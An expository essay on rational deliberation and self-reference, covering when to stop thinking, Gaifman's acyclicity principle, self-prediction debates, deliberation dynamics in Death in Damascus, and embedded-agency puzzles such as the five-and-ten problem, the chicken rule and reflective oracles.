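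The regress then loses much of its force. An agent faces a decision at a given level only if it has options there. At some levels the rational option may be to do nothing, as when any twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worthwhile. The answers at different levels don't have to converge, so Mongin's firm, whose rules never do, could still have a best output and a best rule for choosing it. The agent also doesn't have to represent all these levels. One increasingly popular view is that people decide whether to think again largely by attending to feelings that arise as they deliberate.

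In the example with the invented prices, suppose the agent knows the quote costs $25. Since the quote is worth only $15, not buying it is rational, whatever the agent does next and whether or not it has thought about any higher level.

But separate verdicts can leave an agent with requirements it can't meet together. The traveller can't both follow the best procedure and book the right room, because the procedure leads her to the wrong one. Thorstad holds that theorists should emphasize assessing procedures at least as much as assessing actions. That is advice about what to study, and it doesn't settle which requirement the traveller should meet. She could follow the procedure now and treat the verdict on her booking as evidence about whether to change the procedure.

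His most serious example is a mother who is so busy worrying about food, schooling and electricity bills that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. He thinks she divided her attention rationally but took the loan irrationally, since her family could blame her for it. Blame is weak evidence of irrationality, because people can be angry about the result of a choice that was reasonable at the time. He is more convincing about why the distinction matters. Someone who thinks people don't deserve help if their own irrational choices caused their misfortune needs to know which of the mother's choices to consider.

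It is also unclear which probabilities the standard for actions should use. At even odds, the agent with the 500-digit number does nothing wrong by taking the $100. If the standard used the probabilities of a logically omniscient agent, the same choice would be irrational whenever the number was not prime, and bounded agents would act irrationally most of the time. If it used whatever probabilities the agent happens to have, a person who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents would be rational to bet on it. Thorstad wants to call that bet irrational, so he needs a standard between the two. It would have to specify which arithmetic an agent may leave unfinished. That depends on how much effort the arithmetic takes, so the effort of thinking would after all affect whether the action is rational.

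Even so, this is the most promising of the three answers to what makes stopping rational. It lets an agent be right to stop without having settled every higher level, and it doesn't excuse a bad choice that results from stopping. It is an externalist answer, because the agent may be right to stop without being able to tell that it is.

### Defaults, time limits and reviews

An agent that can't tell whether to stop thinking can still arrange its thinking so that a mistake does little harm. It needs a default action and a limit on how long it can think before taking that action.

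The limit has to cover thinking at every level. An agent that allows itself a minute to choose, another minute to choose how to choose, and so on without end could keep to every limit and never act. The agent also must not decide afresh whether to obey the limit, since that would be one more decision. A timer that makes the machine carry out the default would work, just as hardware runs a default interpreter without calling another program.

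If the agent doesn't know how much time it has, it should get a rough answer quickly and then try to improve it. In Russell and Subramanian's general method for this, the agent runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight, and so on. With the three rules from their example, it would run nothing, then rule 1, then rule 1 again, and then rule 3.

The repetition wastes time, but a machine four times as fast makes up for it. This machine finishes rule 1 after half a second and rule 3 after less than three seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the one the original machine gets from the sequence designed for that deadline. But if there is no deadline and each second of thinking lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount, the agent can't use the method to decide when to stop, so the designer has to supply an aspiration level.

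The default may be poor, so the agent should sometimes review it. Suppose it expects a hundred prime-number choices, each with a new number and a test that costs $20 or $80 with even odds. A quote for the test always costs $5. The agent's default is to take the $100 immediately, but it would average $110 if it bought the quote each time, since the quote is worth $15 before its price is subtracted. A review that takes $200 worth of time would be a waste for a single choice, where it could gain only $10, but it would gain $1,000 over a hundred choices. The agent can therefore be right to follow its default without question at the first choice and to question it later.

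The review works only if the agent has evidence about the alternatives. If it always takes the $100, it never sees what a test costs, and nothing goes visibly wrong. Batali's PRAXIS could have had the same problem with routes that were always slightly too long. The agent can avoid this problem by occasionally departing from the default. Ten quotes would cost $50 and would almost certainly reveal some tests that cost $20.

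The agent also has to decide how often to hold reviews. It can start with a default schedule, such as one review after every hundred choices, and reconsider it at each review. It doesn't have to justify the whole arrangement in advance, because it can correct any part later. But it will judge every part by its own estimates. If it greatly overestimates the value of its time, it will keep a hasty default and rarely review it, because its estimates will support both decisions.

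## Choosing when the choice alters its own reasons

In the examples so far, choosing an option did not change how good it was. The agent's decision had no effect on whether the 500-digit number was prime, for instance. But sometimes the agent's choice helps determine which option is best. An option may then be best according to the agent's theory only until the agent decides to take it.

### A bonus for choosing irrationally

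Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes a man called Adam who faces two boxes, each containing $10. He can take the left box or both. A Mr. Z. then promises him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. Adam trusts Z. completely and knows that Z. reasons perfectly. In this story, a choice is irrational if the person choosing believes another option is better.

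Adam would like the bonus, so he reasons as follows:

1. Without the bonus, he should take both boxes, since $20 is more than $10. Taking one box therefore looks irrational, and would seem to bring him $110.
2. But if he expects $110 from taking one box, taking one box is rational. Z. pays no bonus, and Adam gets $10.
3. Taking both boxes now looks like the irrational choice, and would seem to bring him $120. But if he expects $120, taking both is rational, and again Z. pays no bonus.

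Whichever option he takes in the hope of the bonus, he will immediately wish he had taken the other. Tossing a coin doesn't help. If he tosses it because that seems rational when he can't tell which option is better, he forfeits the bonus and averages $15, so he would do better to take both boxes.

Gaifman compares the offer with the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Calling it neither true nor false avoids this contradiction, but the problem returns with "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it seems to claim. Gaifman answers that the sentence makes no claim. To find out whether it is true, one must first find out whether the sentence it describes is true, and that is the same sentence, so the search never ends.

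Adam can try a similar escape. He can conclude that no rational choice earns the bonus, ignore the offer and take both boxes. The offer then seems to matter again, because taking one box would now be plainly irrational and so would earn $100. Gaifman answers that the offer gives Adam no condition he can use in deliberating, so he should leave it out altogether and take the $20.

The comparison with the Liar is limited because anyone can check afterwards whether Adam has earned the bonus, whereas nobody can evaluate the Liar. If he takes one box on a whim while believing that two would be better, Z. owes him $100. The offer is useless only to Adam, while he is trying to choose rationally.

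A bonus for choosing *rationally* produces no contradiction, but Adam should ignore it too. He takes both boxes and collects $120. Now suppose the second box, which holds $10, is locked, and a locksmith charges $11 to open it. Paying $11 to get $10 is irrational, so if Adam does it for the sake of the bonus, he loses $1 and doesn't get the bonus.

### An expert who forecasts the choice

Few people receive offers like Z.'s, but advice can produce the same kind of loop. In another of Gaifman's cases, a friend called Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who has a good record of predicting what people will do, and Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise. Eve gives refusing a utility of 0. For lending, the numbers are:

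| Outcome | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The money is lost | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Lending has an expected utility of 8.9 under Eve's probabilities and −3.3 under Cassandra's. Eve combines the two opinions, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2. Lending then has an expected utility of −0.86, so she should refuse.

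But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money anyway, and Eve has heard about it. The advice now reverses each time she is about to follow it:

1. If Eve refuses, this prediction fails. Cassandra's record gets worse and her weight falls, say to 0.7. Lending is then worth 0.36, so Eve should lend.
2. If Eve lends, the prediction succeeds and Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8. Lending is then worth less than −0.86, so Eve should refuse.

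A simpler decision procedure does not avoid the problem. Suppose Eve follows anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time and otherwise follows her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record drops to seven out of nine, or 78%, so she no longer counts as an expert and Eve should have followed her heart. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record rises to eight out of nine, and Eve should have listened to her.

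Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't treat a choice as evidence of how good Cassandra's advice is while using that advice to make the choice. She should ignore the prediction about herself and refuse the loan. The failed prediction will count against Cassandra the next time Eve consults her.

### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman generalizes this into a rule. He represents a choice by a sentence of the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A describes something the agent can bring about. Under the *acyclicity principle*, R may refer to A and to the other options, but it may not refer essentially to the agent's choosing among them. A reference is essential if the reason cannot be restated without it.

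Adam's reason for taking both boxes, that $20 is more than $10, isn't about his choosing. His reason against taking both is that he would then have chosen rationally and so lost the bonus he would have earned by taking one box. He can't restate that reason without referring to his choosing, so the principle excludes it.

Besides the paradoxes, Gaifman gives a direct argument for the principle, which is that people can bring about states of affairs but not their own reasons. If Z. offers someone $100 for making A true, that person can earn the money by making A true. Suppose Z. instead offers the $100 for *choosing* to make A true, and clamps a device to the person's head that detects real intentions. The person would then have to try to form an intention just in order to have it, which Gaifman thinks is incoherent.

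The principle has an exception for signalling. A man may meet a friend at the airport, even though she needs no help, so that she will know he chose to come. His reason refers to his choosing, but only as something she will believe. If Z. didn't know that Adam had heard about the bonus, Adam could use the same exception and take one box to make Z. think him irrational.

An agent may also have reasons to prefer one way of choosing over another. A person who finds it distasteful to think only of money can use a higher norm to choose the norm she acts on. Gaifman allows this as long as each norm applies only to the levels below it, not to itself. An agent that accepted this restriction could not give its theory's own verdict as a reason for using that theory.

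The principle also rules out a well-known argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two rational players in the same position must choose alike, so each should cooperate and get 10 instead of 1. Gaifman objects that this reason refers to the player's own choice, and that a player who continues the reasoning will contradict himself, because if the other player is rational and will therefore cooperate, he gets 11 by defecting.

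### Whether an agent may predict its own choice

The acyclicity principle implies that an agent should assign no probabilities to its options while it is deliberating about them. An agent's reasons help to produce its choice, and the principle forbids such reasons from referring to the choosing. An estimate of how likely the agent is to choose A would do that if it were among the reasons. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had defended the same thesis on other grounds.

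An agent's estimate of how likely it is to choose an option can also enter indirectly, through its other probabilities. Suppose an agent gives some past event a probability of 0.5, but would raise this to 0.8 on learning that it will choose A and lower it to 0.2 on learning that it won't. These probabilities are consistent only if the agent thinks it is 50% likely to choose A. Gaifman therefore requires an agent to treat its options as probabilistically independent of everything it thinks the choice has no bearing on.

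He does allow an agent to use a forecast as a shortcut. If someone has fixed her preferences and estimates but calculates slowly, and a quicker friend tells her which option she will choose, she can take it without finishing the calculation, because she has already chosen to act on the result.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) restates his argument, which is about betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She can accept the bet and order red, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability of ordering red, she is certain that she will order it. But then she no longer regards white as a possibility, and has nothing left to decide. If this happened in every choice, a theory of choice would never rule out any option that was still open.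 Levi concludes that nobody should use such probabilities when deliberating. He grants that a person can have them without contradiction, but considers them useless.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that the diner may doubt whether she will order red after she accepts the bet. If so, she should hesitate to pay $10 for it, since she can at best break even. Levi replies that the argument assumes accepting the bet and ordering red is an option fully under her control, and that if she lacks this control, she is predicting rather than deliberating. This reply saves the argument but limits it to agents who have such control, and many agents have good evidence that they sometimes fail to do what they decide.

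Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the whole thesis that agents can't have probabilities for the options they are choosing between. A diner who is still deciding can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol, even if the restaurant serves both. The thesis would also rule out probabilities for other events. A man who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes on holiday to Iraq couldn't have a probability for her worrying while he chooses between Iraq and Italy. Hájek also denies that betting prices measure probabilities when the bet interferes with the outcome. For example, he is almost certain to fall asleep tonight, but a million-dollar bet on it would keep him awake.

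His strongest point about bounded agents is that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. The agent with the 500-digit number may be sure that it will take the prize if its test finds that the number isn't prime, and the $100 otherwise. Halfway through the test, it gives even odds that the number is prime, and it would be strange to forbid it from giving the same odds to taking the prize. Gaifman could accept this example by saying that the agent has already chosen and is only carrying out the calculation, in which case the disagreement is partly about when deliberation ends.

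*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* defends a similar diagnosis. The ban on deliberators assigning probabilities to their own choices holds if one defines probabilities operationally, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey's tradition does, but fails under a trivial extension of that definition. The philosopher James Joyce rejects the ban but accepts much the same idea in other words. This may dissolve the question of whether deliberators have such probabilities, but it leaves open whether they should use them.

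Another objection, from a 2016 paper by the philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis, is that the rules of Spohn and Gaifman don't exclude every loop. Spalding (2025) explains the paper in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox*. A crocodile has seized a child and promises to release it if the parents correctly predict what the crocodile will do. If they predict that it will release the child, it can keep its promise whether or not it releases the child. If they predict that it will eat the child, eating the child makes them right, so it must release the child, but releasing the child makes them wrong.

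Gerogiorgakis argues that the parents will never regret the gloomy prediction, whatever the crocodile does. That prediction and the crocodile's eating the child form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. He thinks the parents can make this prediction while obeying the rules of Spohn and Gaifman, and still start the loop.

Gaifman could reply that the loop arises from the crocodile's promise, which makes the crocodile's action depend on whether the parents have correctly predicted it. The acyclicity principle would therefore forbid the crocodile to use the promise as a reason. But the parents would then have no way to work out what the crocodile will do. An agent that keeps its own reasons free of loops may still have to deal with loops in another agent's reasons.

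### When the decision is itself a cause

Spohn later changed his mind about how to model such choices. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) begins with the toxin puzzle, which Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. The money depends only on whether a brain scanner detects the intention. By noon, drinking will no longer affect the reward, so there will be no reason to drink. Anyone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

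The usual model of this case includes the drinking, the illness, the scanner's verdict and the reward, but not the decision. Spohn adds the decision as a separate variable that causes what the agent does. He calls the result a *reflexive* model, and the recommendation then depends on when the agent decides:

- If it decides at noon, its decision affects only whether it drinks, so it should refuse.
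- If it decides before midnight, its decision affects both the scanner's verdict and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few bad hours, and deciding to refuse brings neither. It should decide to drink and, at noon, drink without reconsidering.

The same distinction matters in choosing whether to smoke. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes the cancer, by some route other than smoking, Spohn thinks a rational person won't have the desire and so won't smoke.

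His advice seems to conflict with Gaifman's principle, since the scanner does the same job as the device clamped to the head. But an agent like Batali's, which can alter its own program, could satisfy both. Before midnight it could program itself to drink automatically at noon. Editing a program is an ordinary action, and the agent can do it for the money without trying to have an intention for its own sake. It would also have to prevent itself from undoing the change at noon, when it would have every reason to.

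Spohn applies the same model to Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff depends on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice. To do so, he has to assume that the agent was committed before it considered the question, and he concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

### Letting the forecast settle

Brian Skyrms took the opposite approach to self-prediction in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). In his account, the agent forecasts its own choice, uses the forecast to evaluate its options, revises the forecast, and repeats this until the forecast reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) used this method to defend *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an option by what it would bring about, given the agent's beliefs about facts outside the agent's influence.

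The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who announces that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier from reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if he is in the city listed there. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. He can't change the entry, so under causal decision theory he should go wherever Death is less likely to be. But leaning towards Aleppo is evidence that the book lists Aleppo.

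Suppose survival is worth 10, death 0, and the ride to Aleppo costs 1. If the predictions are perfect, the man's probability that the entry says Aleppo must equal his probability *p* that he will go there. He survives in Aleppo only if the entry says Damascus, and the other way round:

value of Aleppo = 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1 = 9 − 10*p*

value of Damascus = 10*p*

| Probability that he goes to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
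|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 7 |

When *p* is below 0.45, Aleppo looks better, so he becomes more likely to go there and *p* rises. When *p* is above 0.45, Damascus looks better and *p* falls. At 0.45 the options tie, and he has no reason to revise his forecast. The tie comes below 0.5 because of the ride to Aleppo. At 0.5 the two cities would be equally dangerous, and staying in Damascus would save him the journey.

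Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that a suitable rule for revising the forecast must *seek the good*, which means raising the probability of an action exactly when that action looks better than what the agent currently expects from the whole choice. Many rules do this. Suppose the man raises *p* by 0.02 for every unit by which Aleppo looks better, and lowers it at the same rate when Damascus does. If *p* starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.3, then 0.36, then 0.396, and approaches 0.45.

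If he raises or lowers it by 0.1 per unit instead, he jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 and back forever. Armendt notes that revision in separate steps may oscillate like this, but continuous revision that seeks the good always settles in this problem. An agent that revises in steps can ensure that it settles by taking smaller steps over time.

The ban on self-prediction would keep this process from starting. If the man isn't allowed to assign a probability to going to Aleppo, he can't assign one to the entry in the book either, so causal decision theory gives him no values to compare. Hájek uses cases like this to answer Spohn's claim that probabilities for one's own options play no part in decisions.

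The method also gives a different answer from Gaifman's in Eve's case. Suppose she would give Cassandra a weight of 0.7 if she were sure she would refuse the loan and 0.85 if she were sure she would lend, with the weight rising linearly in between as she becomes more confident that she will lend. Lending is worth 0 when Cassandra's weight is about 0.73, which Eve reaches when she thinks there is about a 20% chance that she will lend. Her deliberation therefore ends in a tie between lending and refusing, whereas Gaifman tells her to refuse.

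### Acting on a tie

When deliberation ends in a tie, the agent must still act. Armendt says the man picks one of the cities, since neither looks better. Arntzenius treats the final probabilities as the decision itself, which he calls a *mixed decision*. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

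Breaking a tie is harder for an agent that knows how it breaks ties. If a program always picks the first of the tied options on its list, and knows this, it will predict that it will take that option. The prediction changes the options' values, so they are no longer tied. The agent needs a way of picking whose outcome it can't predict, with odds that match the forecast it has settled on.

Some philosophers think that the theory should not be indifferent in such cases. In 2007, Andy Egan described a case in which Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But most people who shoot do so because of a brain lesion that also makes them miss. Egan objected that causal decision theory implies that she should shoot, which seems irrational.

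Armendt replies that the theory favours shooting only given her initial beliefs. Once she leans towards shooting, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and the theory favours not shooting. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of shooters have the lesion and always miss, that 10% of non-shooters have it, and that nobody without it misses. The options then tie when she is 50% likely to shoot. Armendt's reply answers the charge that the theory simply recommends shooting. But the theory still permits her to shoot at the tie, which anyone who shares Egan's intuition will find hard to accept.

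In the Damascus tie, the man calculates that each city is worth 4.5, and nearly all of that value comes from the chance of surviving. Yet he believes the predictions are perfect, so he also believes he will die wherever he goes.

Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection in 2014. He added a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to decide where the man goes. Death can predict whether the man accepts the offer, but not how the coin lands. People who accept survive half the time, and people who refuse always die. With a fee of 0.1, those who accept average 4.4, after paying the fee and, when the coin sends them on the ride, the fare. But at the tie the man thinks the toss is worth 4.4 and going to either city is worth 4.5, so he refuses.

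*Dicing with death* defends causal decision theory against Ahmed by following the man's deliberation to its end. In the version where travel is free, he ends up exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. That seems to be the right account of what the theory recommends, but it also confirms that someone who follows the theory will turn down the coin.

### Stopping before the forecast settles

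Each revision of the forecast takes time, and the man may have to leave for Aleppo before he has finished. Armendt separates two principles. One ranks the options by the agent's beliefs at a given moment, and causal decision theory supplies that ranking. The other determines whether to act at that moment or revise again, which is a question for metareasoning.

The formula for the value of a computation is a poor guide here. When *p* is 0.2, the better option seems to be worth 7, and at the tie both options are worth 4.5. An agent that compared these values would conclude that more thought could only make it worse off, and would set out for Aleppo at once. But the figure of 7 is right only if Death is probably in Damascus, and the man's decision to leave is evidence against that. Further deliberation would correct the overestimate, though it would not save his life.

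Limiting deliberation and setting a default action works better. After three of the small revisions described above, the gap between the options has shrunk from 5 to about 1, and more revisions will mostly shrink it further. If the man has no time for more, he can act on the forecast he has. A perfect predictor will find him wherever he goes, so a designer who knew the whole problem would make staying in Damascus the default to save him the ride.

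In other cases an agent should avoid the tie. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will immediately kill anyone who ends up unsure about what to do. Careful deliberation would leave the man unsure. If he commits to either city, he has a 40% chance of survival, even though the other city will then look better. Schwarz uses the case to argue that decision theory also needs to give advice when no option still looks best once the agent has settled on it.

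Functional decision theory avoids the oscillation by treating the choice as the output of a procedure whose result the predictor has also worked out. On this view, the man should suppose that the book would name whichever city his procedure chose. He would die either way, so leaving is worth −1 and staying is worth 0, and he stays. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends the theory, concedes that a full version needs an account of what would follow if a procedure gave an output that logic rules out. An agent that tries to prove facts about its own actions needs such an account too.

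## Reasoning from one's own program

A program can contain a complete description of its own code. Programmers call this technique *quining*, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved that it is always possible. An agent can therefore study itself as it would study any other program. It could prove what follows from each of its possible actions, then take the action with the best provable result. Such an agent can get even the easiest choice wrong, although a sound proof never leads from truths to a falsehood.

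### A proof in favour of the smaller bill

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own code and the code of its world:

```
Agent:
  search for proofs, up to a fixed limit, of sentences of the form
    "if Agent takes 5, World pays x, and
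     if Agent takes 10, World pays y"
  if a proof turns up with x greater than y: take 5
  otherwise: take 10

World:
  if Agent takes 10: pay 10
  if Agent takes 5: pay 5
```

The agent takes $10 unless it finds a proof that favours $5. If its search is long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes $5, contrary to what one would expect.

Part of the explanation is how logicians use the word "if". In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. For an agent that takes $5, "if I take $10, I get $0" is therefore true, and so is "if I take $10, I get $10". But the agent has not chosen yet, so it can't simply assume that it will take $5. The rest of the explanation is *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that are strong enough to describe their own proofs, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic:

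If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P.

With □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. One might expect a system to prove of every sentence that if it is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this only of the sentences it proves anyway. The proof assumes that the system has proved "if P is provable, then P", and then runs as follows:

1. The system can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
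2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, and so is the fact that L is provable. Together these give a proof of P.
3. By the assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. Line 3 is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by line 3, P is true. The system has proved P.

For the agent with the two bills, let P be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The agent's system can reason like this:

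1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search will then find a proof that favours $5.
3. By its code, the agent takes $5.
4. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. So if P is provable, P is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes $5. (Its search has a limit, so the strict argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. That is why the search has to be long enough.)

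Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every line of the proof is correct, and P is true, but the agent wrongly treats P as information about what would happen if it took $10. Further thought won't correct this mistake, because the proof contains no error to find. Experience won't either, because an agent that always takes $5 never sees the result of taking $10.

The code is slightly rigged, because only a proof in favour of $5 can change the agent's action. Suppose the agent instead looks at short proofs first and acts on the first proof it finds about the results of both actions. It will take $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if someone replaces the world with a more complicated program that pays the same amounts, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

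An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. To evaluate an action, it would normally divide the probability that it takes the action and gets a particular result by the probability that it takes the action. If it is certain that it won't take $10, it has to divide zero by zero. Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. For example, an agent may be nearly sure that it will turn left, and think that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, but only because a damaged agent would do badly whichever way it turned, which is a bad reason to always turn left.

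People can have equally strange thoughts about actions they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because she still takes the better bill. But the agent with the spurious proof makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it takes the worse one.

### The chicken rule

In the best-known repair, the agent begins by looking for proofs about what it won't do. If it can prove that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. Researchers call this the *chicken rule*, because the agent plays chicken with the universe. It blocks the spurious proof as follows:

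1. Suppose the agent could prove "if I take $10, I get $0".
2. From the world's code, it can easily prove "if I take $10, I get $10".
3. It can't get both amounts, so these two results prove that it won't take $10.
4. The agent finds this proof and, by the chicken rule, takes $10.
5. Its system has now proved something false. If the system proves only truths, the agent could not have proved the sentence in line 1.

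The agent can still prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. The proof in line 3 is a little longer than the one in line 1, so the first search has to cover longer proofs than the second.

The rule seems to require an agent to act against its own code. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Shmi objected that an agent that correctly analyses its code will see that it takes $10, which leaves it nothing to decide. Vladimir Nesov replied that the agent must have a response ready for every result the analysis could give, before it knows which results are possible. One such response is to do the opposite of what the analysis predicts. The agent never contradicts a correct analysis, because its readiness to do so ensures that the analysis never gives the result it would contradict.

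Ignoring proofs about its own action would not be enough for the agent. Garrabrant imagines a twin that runs the same code and faces the same choice, with both getting nothing unless they choose alike. The agent can prove that they will choose alike. If it can also prove that the twin takes $5, it will conclude that taking $10 would bring nothing, and will take $5. The twin will do the same, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that the twin takes $5. An agent with the chicken rule would infer from these two proofs that it won't take $10, and would therefore take it.

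But that depends on the agent drawing the inference. The chicken rule was designed for a system that proves everything that follows from what it has already proved. Garrabrant points out that a program that finds theorems in a random order might prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take $5". The rule would not apply to the conjunction, and the agent could use the conjunction to complete the spurious proof.

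A puzzle called Troll Bridge shows that the rule can also create trouble. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to it, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge knows the agent's code. If the agent crosses only because of the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. Let Q be the sentence "if I cross, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason:

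1. Suppose Q is provable. The ordinary part of the code will then recommend staying.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, the chicken rule must have made it cross.
3. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true, and by Löb's theorem Q is provable.

The agent therefore doesn't cross. If its system is consistent, the chicken rule never applies, and the agent could apparently have crossed safely. But it can't rule out the explosion without proving that its own system is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

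The chicken rule keeps a sound agent from proving that it won't take an action, but it doesn't ensure that the consequences the agent proves are the ones it should care about. Demski and Garrabrant regard the general question as unsolved. They point out that people who describe a decision problem have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of what solving the problem requires. The agent can't observe where that boundary is.

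### A forecast of the opposite

An agent could estimate the probability of each action it might take instead of proving which one it will take. But a program can obtain a forecast of its own output and then do the opposite, which makes any definite forecast it receives wrong.

The same difficulty arises between two agents. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that knows the other's code, each could try to predict the other by running it. The first program would then run the second, which would run the first, and so on, so neither would ever choose. Giving each player a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help, because the oracle can't in general answer questions about programs that consult it.

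Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve the problem by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A *reflective oracle* takes a program *M* and a number *p* between 0 and 1, and answers whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must follow these rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
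- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, with any odds.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes, and *q* should have been 1. If *q* is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no, and *q* should have been 0. Only *q* = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

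An oracle has to answer every question about every program at once, including programs that ask about each other. The proof that this is possible uses a table of the probabilities of all the oracle's answers. Any such table determines how each program would behave if the oracle answered accordingly, and one can then correct the table to fit that behaviour. A table that needs no correction is a fixed point, and it is a reflective oracle.

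Fallenstein and colleagues show that such a table exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to corrections that allow a range of values, provided the range has no gaps and the corrections don't jump. The third rule ensures that the corrections meet these conditions. If the oracle always had to answer no when the probability was exactly *p*, the correction for the contrary program would jump from 1 to 0 at *q* = 1/2, and it would change every value of *q*.

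An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose it values $10 at 1 and $5 at 0.5. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of $10 − value of $5 + 1) / 2 = (1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes, so it takes the $10. If the two options were equally good, the probability would be exactly 1/2, and a random answer would do no harm. When several agents choose in this way with the same oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium, so in matching pennies each shows heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, since the agents' programs contain none of their own. Skyrms's method of revising a forecast until it settles also ends at a fixed point, but the oracle has one from the start.

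This doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent gets the two values from a model of what would happen if someone replaced its output with one action or the other, so the designer has already separated the agent from the world. The oracle lets the agent evaluate that model even when it contains other agents like itself.

### Computing an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means that some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right answers. Their program works roughly like this:

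1. List every possible question in a fixed order.
2. At stage *k*, give each of the first *k* questions a provisional answer probability, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
3. Run the programs in those questions for *k* steps, and check whether their outputs already conflict with any of the answers.
4. If there is no conflict, refine the answers and go on to the next stage. If every refinement leads to a conflict, go back and change an earlier answer.

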